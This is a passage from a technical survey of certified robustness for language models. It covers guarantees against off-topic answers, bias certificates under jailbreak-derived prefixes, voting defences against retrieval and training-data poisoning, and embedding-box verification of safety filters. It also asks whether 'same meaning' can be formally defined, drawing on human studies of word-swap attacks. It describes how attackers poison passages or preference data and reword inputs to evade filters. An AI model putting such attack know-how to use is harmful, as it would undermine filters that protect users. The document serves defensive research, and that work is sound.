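For answers of one length, the sum is T × 2^(kN) times the probability that the guide itself writes an off-subject answer of that length. In the example above, T × 2^(kN) is 2^82, so to keep the sum below one in a million, the guide would have to go off subject with a probability of at most about 2^−102. A small language model probably goes off subject far more often than that, and checking by sampling would take more than 10^30 answers.

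A tighter proof would not fully close this gap. Suppose a prompt leads L to choose evenly among 64 off-subject continuations at each of the 20 positions. Each complete answer then has a probability of 2^−120, so every answer passes the test and the certificate holds for it, yet the system always goes off subject. An attacker might find such a prompt hard to construct, because chat models are normally much more predictable than this, but the theorem doesn't exclude it.

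*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total probability of harmful output, but only for one given prompt. Their program estimates this probability by sampling and searches first among the continuations most likely to turn harmful.

### Harmful answers on the right subject

A medical chatbot that recommends ten times the correct dose is still on topic. The guide may give "10 mg" and "100 mg" similar probabilities, and the limits for the two answers will then be similar too. Emde and colleagues concede that their guides probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so the method can keep a model on topic but can't align it.

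Because the guide does not take the prompt as input, it also fails to reject answers that are wrong only in context. "Once a year" is a good answer from a tax chatbot to a question about filing returns, but a bad one to "How often should I shower?" Emde and colleagues suggest training the large model to repeat the question's subject in its answer, so that the guide could reject the answer from its text alone. An attacker could also try to make the model include text that the guide rates as very likely, since this loosens the limit for the whole answer.

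### Guarantees about typical prompts

Another approach evaluates how often a model answers acceptably on prompts drawn from a specified random source, rather than how it behaves in the worst case. *Decoding Intelligence* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024), part of a line of work first known as QuaCer, applies this approach to a model's knowledge. It draws prompts from a knowledge graph, a network of facts that links, for instance, a drug to the diseases it treats.

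*Lumos* (2025) describes one such source. A program picks a random drug, a disease it treats and a disease for which doctors should avoid it. It then writes a question asking which drug fits both descriptions, adds three wrong options and shuffles the four. The number of possible questions is very large, but drawing one is easy. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), the published version of the knowledge work, adds distracting text and synonyms, and reports that this ordinary noise exposed weaknesses in leading models.

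The certificate is a Clopper-Pearson interval, which smoothing also uses to bound a vote share. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, applied it to bias. They gave a model two prompts that differed only in a person's gender, and a program checked the answers for stereotypes or unequal treatment. They tested each of 250 prompt pairs about professions with 50 randomly drawn prefixes and computed a 95% interval for the share of unbiased results. The table shows the average interval for prefixes derived from known jailbreaks, on models from 2023 and 2024.

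| Model | Unbiased without a prefix | Average interval with random prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 22% to 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 44% to 67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 60% to 83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 80% to 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 92% to 100% |

These models get similar results on the ordinary test, but the intervals clearly separate most of them. GPT-4 was also unbiased 99.9% of the time with the original version of the main jailbreak, so testing only that prompt would have missed the problem. Some of the high scores come from refusals, which count as unbiased.

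Fifty samples can't establish a very low failure rate. Even if all 50 results are unbiased, the interval's lower end is 92.9%, so the true rate of biased results could still be as high as one in 14. Raising the lower end to 99.9% would take about 3,700 results, all unbiased.

As with smoothing, the 95% is confidence in the sampling, not the share of good answers. The interval guarantees nothing about any particular prompt. If one prefix in a million causes biased answers, 50 samples will almost certainly miss it, and the interval will still be correct. Chaudhary and colleagues state that their certificates describe average behaviour. Of 250 intervals at 95% confidence, up to about a dozen can be expected to miss the true share of good answers.

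The interval also does not account for uncertainty in the checking program's verdicts, which matched human judgement in only 76% of cases in the test on professions.

The guarantee also does not extend to prompts from another source. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) lets a model answer unaided only when its stated confidence exceeds a cutoff. Qwen2.5-7B was certified for an error rate of at most 20% on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and had an error rate of 10.8% in the test. With a cutoff chosen on ARC for the same limit, its error rate was 30.8% on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B, which was not certified on ARC, had an error rate of 49.6% on TruthfulQA.

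### Random changes to a prompt

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, certify individual prompts against accidental changes, such as typos, stray markup or a different layout. They found that these changes often shift a model's internal values in a consistent direction, so the average over altered prompts differs from the value for the original. They predict this shift with a linear formula and subtract it.

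The certificate compares the right label's lead with the average loss from random changes plus an allowance for variation. One version sets the allowance using Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that at most a tenth of random outcomes are more than 3.16 standard deviations from the average. Suppose the right label leads by 5 points, and random changes reduce the lead by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Certification requires a lead of 3 + 3.16 = 6.16, so this prompt fails. If the correction cuts the average loss to 0.5, the required lead falls to 3.66 and the prompt passes.

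The table shows the average share of prompts certified this way before and after the correction.

| Model | Layout changes | Typos, markup and look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% → 17.4% | 20.7% → 29.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.9% → 36.4% | 8.8% → 13.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.4% → 55.7% | 32.4% → 63.8% |

The model runs only once per prompt, far fewer times than with smoothing, but the defender needs access to its internals. The correction also lowered accuracy on unaltered prompts by an average of 1% to 16%, depending on the model and the type of change.

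A certified prompt may still fail on up to a tenth of its random variants, so the guarantee does not cover deliberate attacks. In the tests, nearly all variants of certified prompts still produced the right answer.

These certificates apply to classification, in which the first generated token is the answer. For longer answers, Zhou and colleagues tried correcting values in the middle of the network. On school mathematics problems, this recovered up to 69% of the accuracy that Qwen had lost to random changes. This measurement is promising, but it does not guarantee anything about the generated text.

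### Voting over retrieved passages

Many chatbots search a collection of documents and give the retrieved passages to the model along with the question. An attacker who can plant or edit one document may control the answer without editing the prompt directly. If the model reads all the passages together, one corrupted passage can influence every token of the answer.

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, prevents this by having the model process each passage separately. Ghitu and Wicker describe two versions. The first generates an answer from each passage, collects the keywords that appear in many of the answers, and asks the model to write a final answer from those keywords. The second combines the next-token probabilities from the separate passages and generates the most likely token only if it is sufficiently more probable than the second most likely.

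The second version gives a simple bound if the system averages the probabilities. With ten passages, one corrupted passage can change the average probability of any token by at most 0.1, and the lead of one token over another by at most 0.2. A token that leads by more than 0.2 therefore stays in first place. If every token of an answer has such a lead, the guarantee covers the whole answer, because the earlier tokens also stay fixed at each step.

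Guarantees are harder to prove for keywords because an attacker can influence which ones are kept. Suppose a keyword must appear in at least three answers to be kept, and the attacker controls two of the ten passages. A keyword found only in answers from the corrupted passages can't reach the cutoff, and one found in three clean answers always does. But a keyword found in one or two clean answers may pass or fail, depending on what the attacker writes. A proof has to cover every final answer that could result from any combination of these uncertain keywords.

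Reading each passage separately works less well when no single passage contains the answer. If one passage gives a person's birthplace and another gives that town's population, neither alone is enough to answer a question about the population of the person's birthplace. Voting also fails if the attacker controls most of the retrieved passages.

### Poisoned training data

Ghitu and Wicker use voting to defend against poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training examples. They divide the examples into separate groups, train one model on each, and have the models vote on every token. One altered example can affect only one group, so k altered examples can change at most k votes.

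A *stability* guarantee means the output does not change at all, and a *validity* guarantee means the attacker cannot cause a particular harmful output. A single token is stable against k altered examples if it leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes.

Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a harmful request. Ten choose "Sorry", nine choose "I", as in "I can't help", and one chooses "Sure". Changing one vote can make "I" the winner, so the word is not stable against even one altered example, but that change is harmless. An attacker must change seven votes for "Sure" to win outright, since six would give it only a tie. Validity measures this resistance to a harmful change, which matters more for safety than stability does.

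To cover several tokens, the method certifies each position separately and uses the smallest result as the guarantee for the whole sequence. This is slow because all the models must finish voting on one token before any can start on the next. They can vote on whole phrases instead, but the votes are then split among different wordings, which weakens the guarantee.

In the largest experiment, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of an AI agent calling software tools into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on each group. For the median test case, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid tool call. The highest possible guarantee is about 250 examples, when all 500 models vote for the same call, so the models nearly always agreed.

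The system chose the right tool only 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Training only the last three layers made processing a request about six times as fast but cut accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

The second experiment used human preference data, which developers use to train models to be helpful and harmless. With 20 groups, a unanimous vote is stable against at most nine altered examples. The table gives the range across three small models, with the basic voting method for each guarantee. The sampling settings for stability and validity differed slightly.

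| Altered examples | First token cannot change | First token cannot become the unsafe one | Tokens guaranteed unchanged | Tokens before the unsafe text can continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86–95% | 100% | 5.8–6.3 | 20–25 |
| 5 | 45–70% | 96–99% | 1.3–2.1 | 18–22 |
| 9 | 10–46% | 26–55% | 0.3–0.5 | 8–9 |

With one altered example, a run-off between the leading tokens raised the number of unchanged tokens to about eight. Another method bounds how many of 100 prompts the same poisoned examples can affect. With nine altered examples, it raised the share of first tokens that could not become unsafe to between 93% and 99%. This share is an average over the 100 prompts, so it doesn't protect a particular prompt that an attacker targets.

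The guarantee also covers only the exact wording of the harmful text. The experiment used one unsafe reply per prompt as its target, and a proof that the model can't produce that reply doesn't rule out a paraphrase that gives the same instructions. Ruling out all paraphrases would require a list of them or a formal definition of what they have in common.

Ghitu and Wicker also ran a poisoning attack that altered 10% of the preference data, far more than any of these certificates cover. It succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% of the time against the vote of 20. Every model in the vote starts from the same pretrained network, so the proof does not cover poison in the pretraining data. The proof also assumes that the user's prompt is fixed, so it does not cover jailbreaks.

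## Regions of embeddings in place of sets of sentences

Nobody can list every paraphrase of a request, so the guarantees described so far cover fixed kinds of edits or exact wordings. Some researchers avoid listing paraphrases by using a sentence encoder, a network that turns each sentence into one embedding and places sentences with similar meanings close together. They choose a region of the embedding space and prove that a classifier gives every point in it the same label. The proof covers every sentence whose embedding falls in the region, including sentences that nobody has thought of.

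In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) studied this approach with two filters meant to run in front of a chatbot. One detects questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other detects medical questions. Their main encoder has 22 million parameters and outputs 384 numbers, which they reduced to 30. A two-layer classifier then picks the label, and was right on about 94% of test sentences in both tasks. The proofs cover only this classifier, not the encoder.

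### Balls, boxes and rotated boxes

The simplest region is a ball of radius ε around a sentence's embedding. Verification programs usually define distance as the largest difference in any coordinate, which makes the ball a cube with sides of length 2ε.

Unlike images, sentences are isolated points in embedding space. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) point out in *ANTONIO* that a ball small enough to verify is unlikely to contain any sentence except the one at its centre. If it contains no others, the proof gives no more assurance than running the classifier on that sentence.

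The tool ANTONIO draws a box around the embeddings of a sentence and several of its variants, much as interval bound propagation draws a box around the embeddings of a word's synonyms. The convex hull would fit more tightly, but the computation needed to construct it grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions, which is about 3 × 10^18 for 17 sentences in 30 dimensions.

Rotating the box removes some of the empty space with less computation. Suppose a sentence and three variants have the two-dimensional embeddings (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The upright box measures 3 by 3, with an area of 9 and empty corners at (0, 3) and (3, 0). A box aligned with the diagonal measures 4.24 by 1.41, with an area of 6. In higher dimensions, ANTONIO uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and aligns the box with them.

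### From a sentence to a verified region

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Generate variants of each sentence with typos, with repeated, deleted or reordered words, or with a language model's rephrasings.
2. Run the encoder on the sentence and its variants.
3. Rotate the embeddings and draw a box around each group.
4. Train the classifier on damaging points, which a search program finds inside the boxes.
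5. Use a verification program to try to prove that the classifier gives the right label throughout each box.

Casadio and colleagues judge the result by two measures. *Verifiability* is the share of regions for which the proof succeeds. *Generalisability* is the share of computer-generated variants whose embeddings fall inside at least one region. The table shows both measures for a classifier with ordinary training, verified with ERAN, a verifier based on linear bounds.

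| Region | Robot questions: proved | Variants inside | Medical questions: proved | Variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 2.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Boxes around variants | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |
| One box for the whole class | 0.0% | 50.9% | 0.0% | 37.1% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain almost no variants. Making them ten times as wide multiplies their volume by 10^30, because the space has 30 dimensions, but nearly all the proofs then fail. The single box in the last row initially contained sentences from the other class. A program trimmed it to exclude all the known ones, but the proof still failed. Splitting the class into 250 clusters, each with its own box, raised the proved share to only 0.4% for robot questions and 4.1% for medical ones.

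A region's shape matters as well as its size. For robot questions, the boxes around variants have about the same average volume as the larger cubes, but they contain more variants and are easier to verify.

Better training and a stronger verifier helped much more. For classifiers trained on damaging points, Marabou, a complete verifier, verified 45.1% of the boxes around word-level variants of robot questions and 82.2% of those around rephrased medical questions. Adding the rephrasings to the training data as ordinary examples lowered the medical figure to 38.2%, from 61.6% with ordinary training.

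Another tool, α,β-CROWN, verified 88.4% of the medical boxes for the best classifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools. The contest still includes a text benchmark that Casadio's group contributed in 2024.

### How many of the covered sentences are new

The generalisability figures in the table include variants in every box, whether or not the proof succeeded. ERAN's proofs succeeded for fewer than 2% of the boxes used to calculate the 47.7% for robot questions.

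In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only variants in proved boxes. For medical questions, Marabou proved 73.5% of the boxes, which contained 70.6% of the variants. For robot questions, it proved 21.9% of the boxes, which contained 21.7% of the variants.

The close match between the two figures suggests a flaw in the test. The medical count uses 15,530 variants, exactly the number that the researchers generated to build the boxes, before a filter removed some of them. If these are the same sentences, most of them are inside a box because the box was drawn around them. The share of variants covered would then follow the share of boxes proved, regardless of how well the encoder grouped paraphrases, and we could infer little about unseen sentences from the 70.6%.

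The cubes provide a fairer test because they are built without the variants. At ε = 0.05 they contained 38.5% of the variants of robot questions, which is some evidence that the encoder places rewordings close together. But ERAN verified none of those cubes, and the variants were generated by programs rather than written by people.

### The embedding gap

The embedding gap is the mismatch between a region of points and the sentences it is supposed to represent. Casadio and colleagues use the term in two senses: many points in a region match no sentence, and sentences with different meanings can have embeddings in the same region. There is no general way to turn a region back into a list of sentences, so a person cannot check what a region contains by reading it.

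*Embedding error*, the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the wrong class, measures the second problem. The highest value was 0.09%, or three of the 3,400 boxes for robot questions, and none of the 989 medical boxes had an error. One misplaced sentence, "You a chump", was inside a proved box, so the classifier is guaranteed to treat it as a question about being a robot.

The 0.09% figure probably understates how often a proved box is wrong. The number of errors changed with the classifier even when the boxes stayed the same, which suggests that errors were counted only among proved boxes, while the percentage was calculated over all boxes. About 744 boxes were proved in that experiment, so three errors would be 0.4% of them.

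A larger problem is that the variants can have the wrong meaning. The chat model Vicuna rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. Two people checked a sample of variants. One judged that 20% of Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions no longer belonged in that class, and the other judged that 24% didn't, although they often disagreed about which ones. Embedding error excludes these cases because it counts only variants of sentences from the other class.

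If a box contains a rephrasing with the wrong meaning, verifying the box guarantees that the classifier mislabels that rephrasing. Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad rephrasings by discarding those whose embeddings differed too much from the original's. This filter removed a third of Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions, but it relies on the same encoder, so it misses any change of meaning that the encoder doesn't represent.

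Such mistakes do less harm if the defender verifies only the class that the filter should catch, as Casadio and colleagues recommend. They suggest sending questions in that class to a simple rule-based system instead of the language model. A harmless sentence in a verified region would then get an unnecessary standard reply, but the proof would not cause the filter to miss a medical question.

A larger encoder did not solve the problem. Marabou verified at most 24.9% of the medical boxes with a 2.7-billion-parameter encoder, compared with 73.5% with the 22-million-parameter one, because the larger encoder spread the variants over far bigger boxes.

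### The worst point in a box

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied the idea to safety filters in May 2026. They trained three filters, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and verified only the last step of each. By that point, the network has turned the whole text into one vector x. The filter computes

z = w·x + b, then f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It labels the text harmful if f(x) is above a threshold τ.

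The researchers drew a box around the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts. Let l_i and u_i be the lower and upper limits of the box in coordinate i. The lowest z anywhere in the box is

z_min = b + the sum over i of min(w_i·l_i, w_i·u_i).

This is the interval rule for a linear step. Since f rises with z, the whole box is certified if f is above τ at the point with the lowest z. The calculation takes one pass through the coordinates and is exact, because looseness cannot build up over a single step.

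Suppose the four points from the rotation example are the vectors of harmful texts, with w = (1, −1), b = 1.5 and τ = 0.5. Their z values are 1.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 1.5, so f is at least 0.62 and the filter flags all four texts. The upright box has its lowest z at (0, 3), where z = 0 − 3 + 1.5 = −1.5 and f = 0.18, which is below τ, so certification fails. The rotated box excludes that corner, and its lowest z is 0.5, where f = 0.62, so certification succeeds.

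Kezins and colleagues used rotated boxes, and also tried clustering the toxic examples and giving each cluster its own box. The table gives their results at the threshold that best balanced missed texts against false alarms. The first two rows come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts kept for testing.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts flagged | 86% | 85% | 100% |
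| Harmless texts flagged | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Threshold τ | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Lowest f among the 10,000 toxic texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Single box certified | no | no | no |
| Set of smaller boxes certified | no | no | no |
| Covered by the Gaussian mixture | 55% | 90% | 80% |

The paper gives one verdict for each set of smaller boxes, so some boxes in a set may have passed individually.

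### A probability in place of a box

The last row replaces the box with a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clouds fitted to the toxic examples. The filter's last step turns each cloud into a bell curve of z values, so a standard formula gives the share of the cloud above the threshold. If z averages 1 in a cloud, with a standard deviation of 1, then 84% of the cloud is above a threshold of τ = 0.5. The overall figure is the average of these shares, weighted by the size of each cloud.

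This is the probability that the filter flags a point drawn at random from the fitted clouds. It applies to real harmful texts only if the clouds describe them well, and the test results suggest that they don't. The mixture gives 55% for BERT, but the filter flagged 86 of the 100 harmful test texts. For Llama, the mixture gives 80%, but the filter flagged all 100. Gaps this large can't be due to chance if the test texts came from the same source as the 10,000.

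Lowering the threshold raised coverage to 100% (rounded) for BERT and 98% for GPT-2. According to the paper's test figures, the BERT filter would then also flag 59% of harmless texts, and the GPT-2 filter 83%.

### From a bad point to a safety hole

A failed box contains a point the filter would label safe, but there may be no text that produces it. In the example above, the filter flags all four texts, yet the upright box fails because of a corner that none of them produces. Kezins and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the failed boxes prove that all three filters have safety holes.

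They acknowledge that they can't turn the bad point into a prompt, and call doing so "fundamentally impossible". That claim is too strong for points that come from text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in standard GPT-type models, different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors, so in principle a vector produced by a prompt identifies that prompt.

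In practice, Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery method needs the vectors at every position in the text, and they leave efficient recovery from the final vector alone to future work. The method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also needs the vectors at every position. Even a perfect method would probably find no prompt that produces the vector at the worst corner of a box. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their vectors are isolated points, and a corner computed from the box's limits is very unlikely to be one of them. A real prompt might still produce a vector near that corner, on the wrong side of the threshold, but the box calculation can't determine whether one does.

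Simpler evidence shows that the filters do miss some real toxic texts. Kezins and colleagues ran the filters on the 10,000 toxic texts and found some that scored far below the thresholds, as the table shows. The labels are not always clear-cut, however. In one of the two examples the paper prints, a list of sexist remarks is followed by an innocuous reply about local news.

A single box drawn around all 10,000 examples must fail, however tightly it fits, because it includes the texts that the filter misses.

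This kind of filter can be tested more tightly without a box. Its last step is linear before the final rescaling, so its lowest value over the convex hull of the examples always occurs at one of the examples. The hull can therefore be certified if and only if the filter flags every example, which anyone can check by running the filter on them. This avoids constructing the hull, which is infeasible in thousands of dimensions. A failed box is informative only when the filter flags every example inside it, and then the point the filter misses may be in the box only because of the box's shape.

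### Harmful prompts outside the region

A certificate for a box would not cover harmful texts whose vectors fall outside it. To measure how many do, Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 toxic texts and tested them on 100 others they had held out. A single box captured 83% of the held-out texts for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama, and splitting Llama's box into smaller ones raised its share to at most 28%. Even if Llama's single box had passed certification, the guarantee would have excluded more than three quarters of the held-out texts.

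They attribute the low figure mainly to Llama spreading harmful texts over a wider area, but the number of coordinates probably explains much of it. A new text falls outside the box if any of its coordinates is higher or lower than in every earlier example. After 9,900 examples, the chance of this is 2 in 9,901 for each coordinate. If the coordinates were independent, a new text would stay inside the box 86% of the time with the smallest GPT-2's 768 coordinates and 44% of the time with Llama's 4,096. The first figure is close to the measured 83%, and the second accounts for most of the drop.

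A region large enough to contain most harmful texts can also contain many harmless ones. GPT-2's box contained at least 44% of the harmless test texts, so certifying it would have guaranteed that the filter flags those texts.

All 10,000 examples were toxic texts, so the regions do not cover other kinds of harm, such as requests for help with weapons or privacy violations.

The main limitation for attacks is that the proof starts at the last layer. It doesn't bound how far a suffix or a rewording can move a prompt's vector, so a small edit could move even a harmful prompt from well inside the certified box to outside it.

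## Whether "same meaning" can be formally specified

The embedding boxes in the previous section let in some sentences with the wrong meaning and left out many with the right one. A sceptic can argue that any formal set will have the same faults:

1. A certificate needs a set with exact membership, so that every text is either in it or out of it.
2. The set that matters to users contains the texts that mean the same as the original, or that deserve the same label.
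3. This relation depends on context, is vague and is not transitive. (If a relation is transitive and A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C.)
4. So any formal set either leaves out real variants or lets in texts with a different meaning.

Kezins and colleagues start from the same difficulty in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, writing that finding a workable, meaningful neighbourhood around a text "remains an open problem".

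The two faults have different effects. If B(x) leaves out a real variant, the certificate is still true but covers less than the user hoped. If B(x) includes a text that deserves another label, the certificate guarantees a mistake on that text. To show that certificates for text are worthless, the sceptic would also have to show that no useful set can keep the second fault rare.

### Exact sets are easy to write down

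Step 1 holds for any certificate about the variants of a given text. The VALID system of Emde and colleagues avoids this step because its limits hold for every possible prompt, but they have to specify which answers are unwanted.

It is easy to define a set of texts exactly, for example as "every text within two edits of x" or "every text that a certain program scores above 0.9 for similarity to x". It is hard to show that the texts in such a set are the ones that mean the same as x. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) makes a similar point about artificial languages whose rules list the sentences that are true by meaning alone. The rules pick out a class of sentences and label it "true by meaning alone", but they don't explain why the label belongs to that class rather than to another defined just as precisely. Similarly, a synonym table fixes which swaps a proof must cover, but it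 is no evidence that the words in it are synonyms.

### Same meaning and same label

Step 2 conflates having the same meaning with having the same correct label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

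More often, sentences with different meanings belong in the same class. Casadio and colleagues want a filter to recognise every question about whether the user is talking to a machine, because proposed laws would require chatbots to disclose that they are machines. That class includes both "Are you a Robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?", although an honest chatbot would answer yes to the first and no to the second.

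A certificate for a classifier only needs the label to stay correct, not the meaning to stay the same. If every text has exactly one correct label, "deserves the same label" is a transitive relation, so step 3's claim about transitivity is false for classification.

### Context, vagueness and chains

"Bachelor" and "unmarried man" are the standard philosophical example of synonyms, yet "unmarried man" cannot replace "bachelor" in "bachelor of arts". Quine considered treating that phrase as a single word, but this would require a definition of "word".

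In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) measured how context affects people's judgments of whether a word swap preserves meaning. Crowdworkers rated swaps from four attack programs on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that the meaning is preserved) to 7 (strongly agree). For each program, they rated 100 swaps as bare word pairs and another 100 inside a short stretch of text. Swaps from PWWS, a program that takes its synonyms from WordNet, averaged 3.83 as bare pairs but only 2.70 in context. Hauser and colleagues explain that WordNet's words are often related to the original in a sense that doesn't fit the passage.

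Context is manageable for a formal set, because a rule can depend on the whole text. Jia and colleagues, for example, use a language model to remove improbable swaps. Vagueness is harder. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label short reviews as positive or negative. On unaltered reviews, the participants chose the dataset's label 88.78% of the time. Some of the other answers were probably careless, but some reviews are mixed, and nobody can say exactly which variants of a mixed review deserve the same label.

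The best-known evidence on transitivity comes from the lists of Jia and colleagues, in which a chain of neighbours connects "good" to "terrible" in small steps and places both in one large group. Of the roughly 31,000 words outside that group, 79% had no neighbours, so the lists offer no substitute for nearly half of the vocabulary.

This result shows that closeness in one vector space is not transitive. It is not evidence against exact sameness of meaning, which must be transitive if it exists. The sceptic therefore has to choose between exact synonymy, which may have no examples, and close similarity, which is common but is not preserved over long chains.

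A certificate starts from one text, so it doesn't require "same meaning" to be transitive, but chains of substitutions limit how many texts can have one. Suppose the blank in "a ___ film" can be filled with "excellent", "good", "fair", "poor" or "terrible", and each word can be replaced by its immediate neighbours in that list. A correct classifier labels the first three sentences positive and the last two negative. "A fair film" and "a poor film" can't have certificates, because each can be turned into the other by an allowed substitution and their labels differ. The other three sentences can have one.

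If every text along a chain had a certificate, they would all have the same label. When swaps work in both directions, any chain from a positive text to a negative one must therefore include at least two texts without a certificate, and better proofs can't remove this limit.

### Do exact synonyms exist?

Quine doubted that anyone could explain exact synonymy without arguing in a circle. Dictionaries can't settle the matter, because lexicographers report synonyms they believe already exist. A more promising test is whether one expression can replace another in every sentence without making a true sentence false. But in a language limited to plain description, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pass this test despite differing in meaning, because they perhaps apply to exactly the same animals.

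The test becomes strict enough if the language also contains sentences such as "necessarily, all and only bachelors are unmarried men". But understanding "necessarily" here requires already knowing which sentences are true by meaning alone, and Quine needed synonymy to explain those.

Goodman (1949), in *On Likeness of Meaning*, concluded that no two different expressions have exactly the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that "unicorn" and "centaur" apply to the same things, because neither applies to anything, but a unicorn picture is not a centaur picture. Goodman therefore required that the compounds formed from two synonyms also apply to the same things. Every pair fails this test, because there is always a phrase such as "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man", which is a bachelor-description but not an unmarried-man-description.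 Goodman therefore treated likeness of meaning as a matter of degree. If only contrived phrases separate two expressions, they are closer in meaning than "unicorn" and "centaur".

Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that people have a working grasp of truth by meaning before any theory of it, so the lack of a definition doesn't make the notion empty. Goodman had denied having this grasp in a 1947 letter to Quine and the philosopher Morton White, writing that he could not tell whether a given sentence was true by meaning alone.

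Grice and Strawson's reply seems right about clear cases. Few readers would object to "movie" in place of "film" in a review. But defining a perturbation set requires deciding every case, including the unclear ones, and an ordinary grasp of meaning isn't enough to do that.

In his paper, Quine conceded that for most purposes, having two terms apply to the same things is "the nearest approximation to synonymy we need care about". He also accepted one fully clear kind of synonymy, in which people introduce a new expression as an abbreviation of an old one.

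### How readers judge altered texts

The philosophical arguments don't show how badly the sets that researchers use fail to capture "same meaning". Several groups have tested this by showing people altered texts, most of which had already caused a classifier to err.

Morris and colleagues asked ten people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the changes in altered reviews preserved the meaning. They didn't ask whether the texts were "similar", because people may call long texts similar if only a few words differ. Texts from TextFooler averaged 3.28, and texts from the 2018 genetic attack that Jia and colleagues adapted averaged 2.70. Both were well below 4, the rating for agreeing that the meaning was preserved. In one case, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

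Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many successful attacks preserve meaning. They counted an attack as valid only if every swap in it had an average rating of at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). About 24% of TextFooler's swaps passed in context. If swaps are independent, an attack with two swaps is valid about 6% of the time, and an attack with three about 1% of the time. Averaging over the number of swaps per attack, they concluded that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

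They think this estimate of the share of valid attacks is too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes at once. But it could also be too low, because if the good swaps are concentrated in certain texts, more attacks will consist entirely of good swaps. In the extreme case, where each text has only good swaps or only bad ones, about 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid.

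Dyrmishi and colleagues tested nine attacks on reviews of up to 50 words. The table combines their results for five of these attacks with results from Hauser and colleagues. FGA is Jia and colleagues' faster version of the 2018 genetic attack.

| Attack | Readers chose the original label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) | Swaps rated above 5 of 7 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 88.8% | – | – |
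| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | not tested |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 7% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 3% |

BERT-Attack and BAE take their substitutes from a language model that predicts which words fit the gap. A word can fit and still change the meaning, since "good" and "bad" fit most of the same sentences. When readers labeled texts altered by BAE, they chose the original label only slightly more often than chance.

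Across all nine attacks, readers chose the original label for 71.86% of the altered reviews. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe the remaining 28% as a change in how people understand the text. But readers disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the unaltered reviews, so the changes account for only about 17 percentage points.

The FGA row is the closest to a human test of the synonym sets that Jia and colleagues certified. Readers gave FGA's texts a mediocre rating for meaning but mostly chose the original label, and the drop from 88.8% was not statistically significant. But the study collected only about 210 labels per attack, so the true drop could be as large as ten points. It also let FGA change at most 20% of the words, while the certificates cover changes to every word.

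### Stricter limits leave out more real variants

Morris and colleagues also tried to repair TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and added a grammar checker. Ratings of how well the changed text preserved meaning rose to about 4, but the attack succeeded far less often.

| Reviews | Meaning rating (1 to 5), before → after | Attack success, before → after |
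|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
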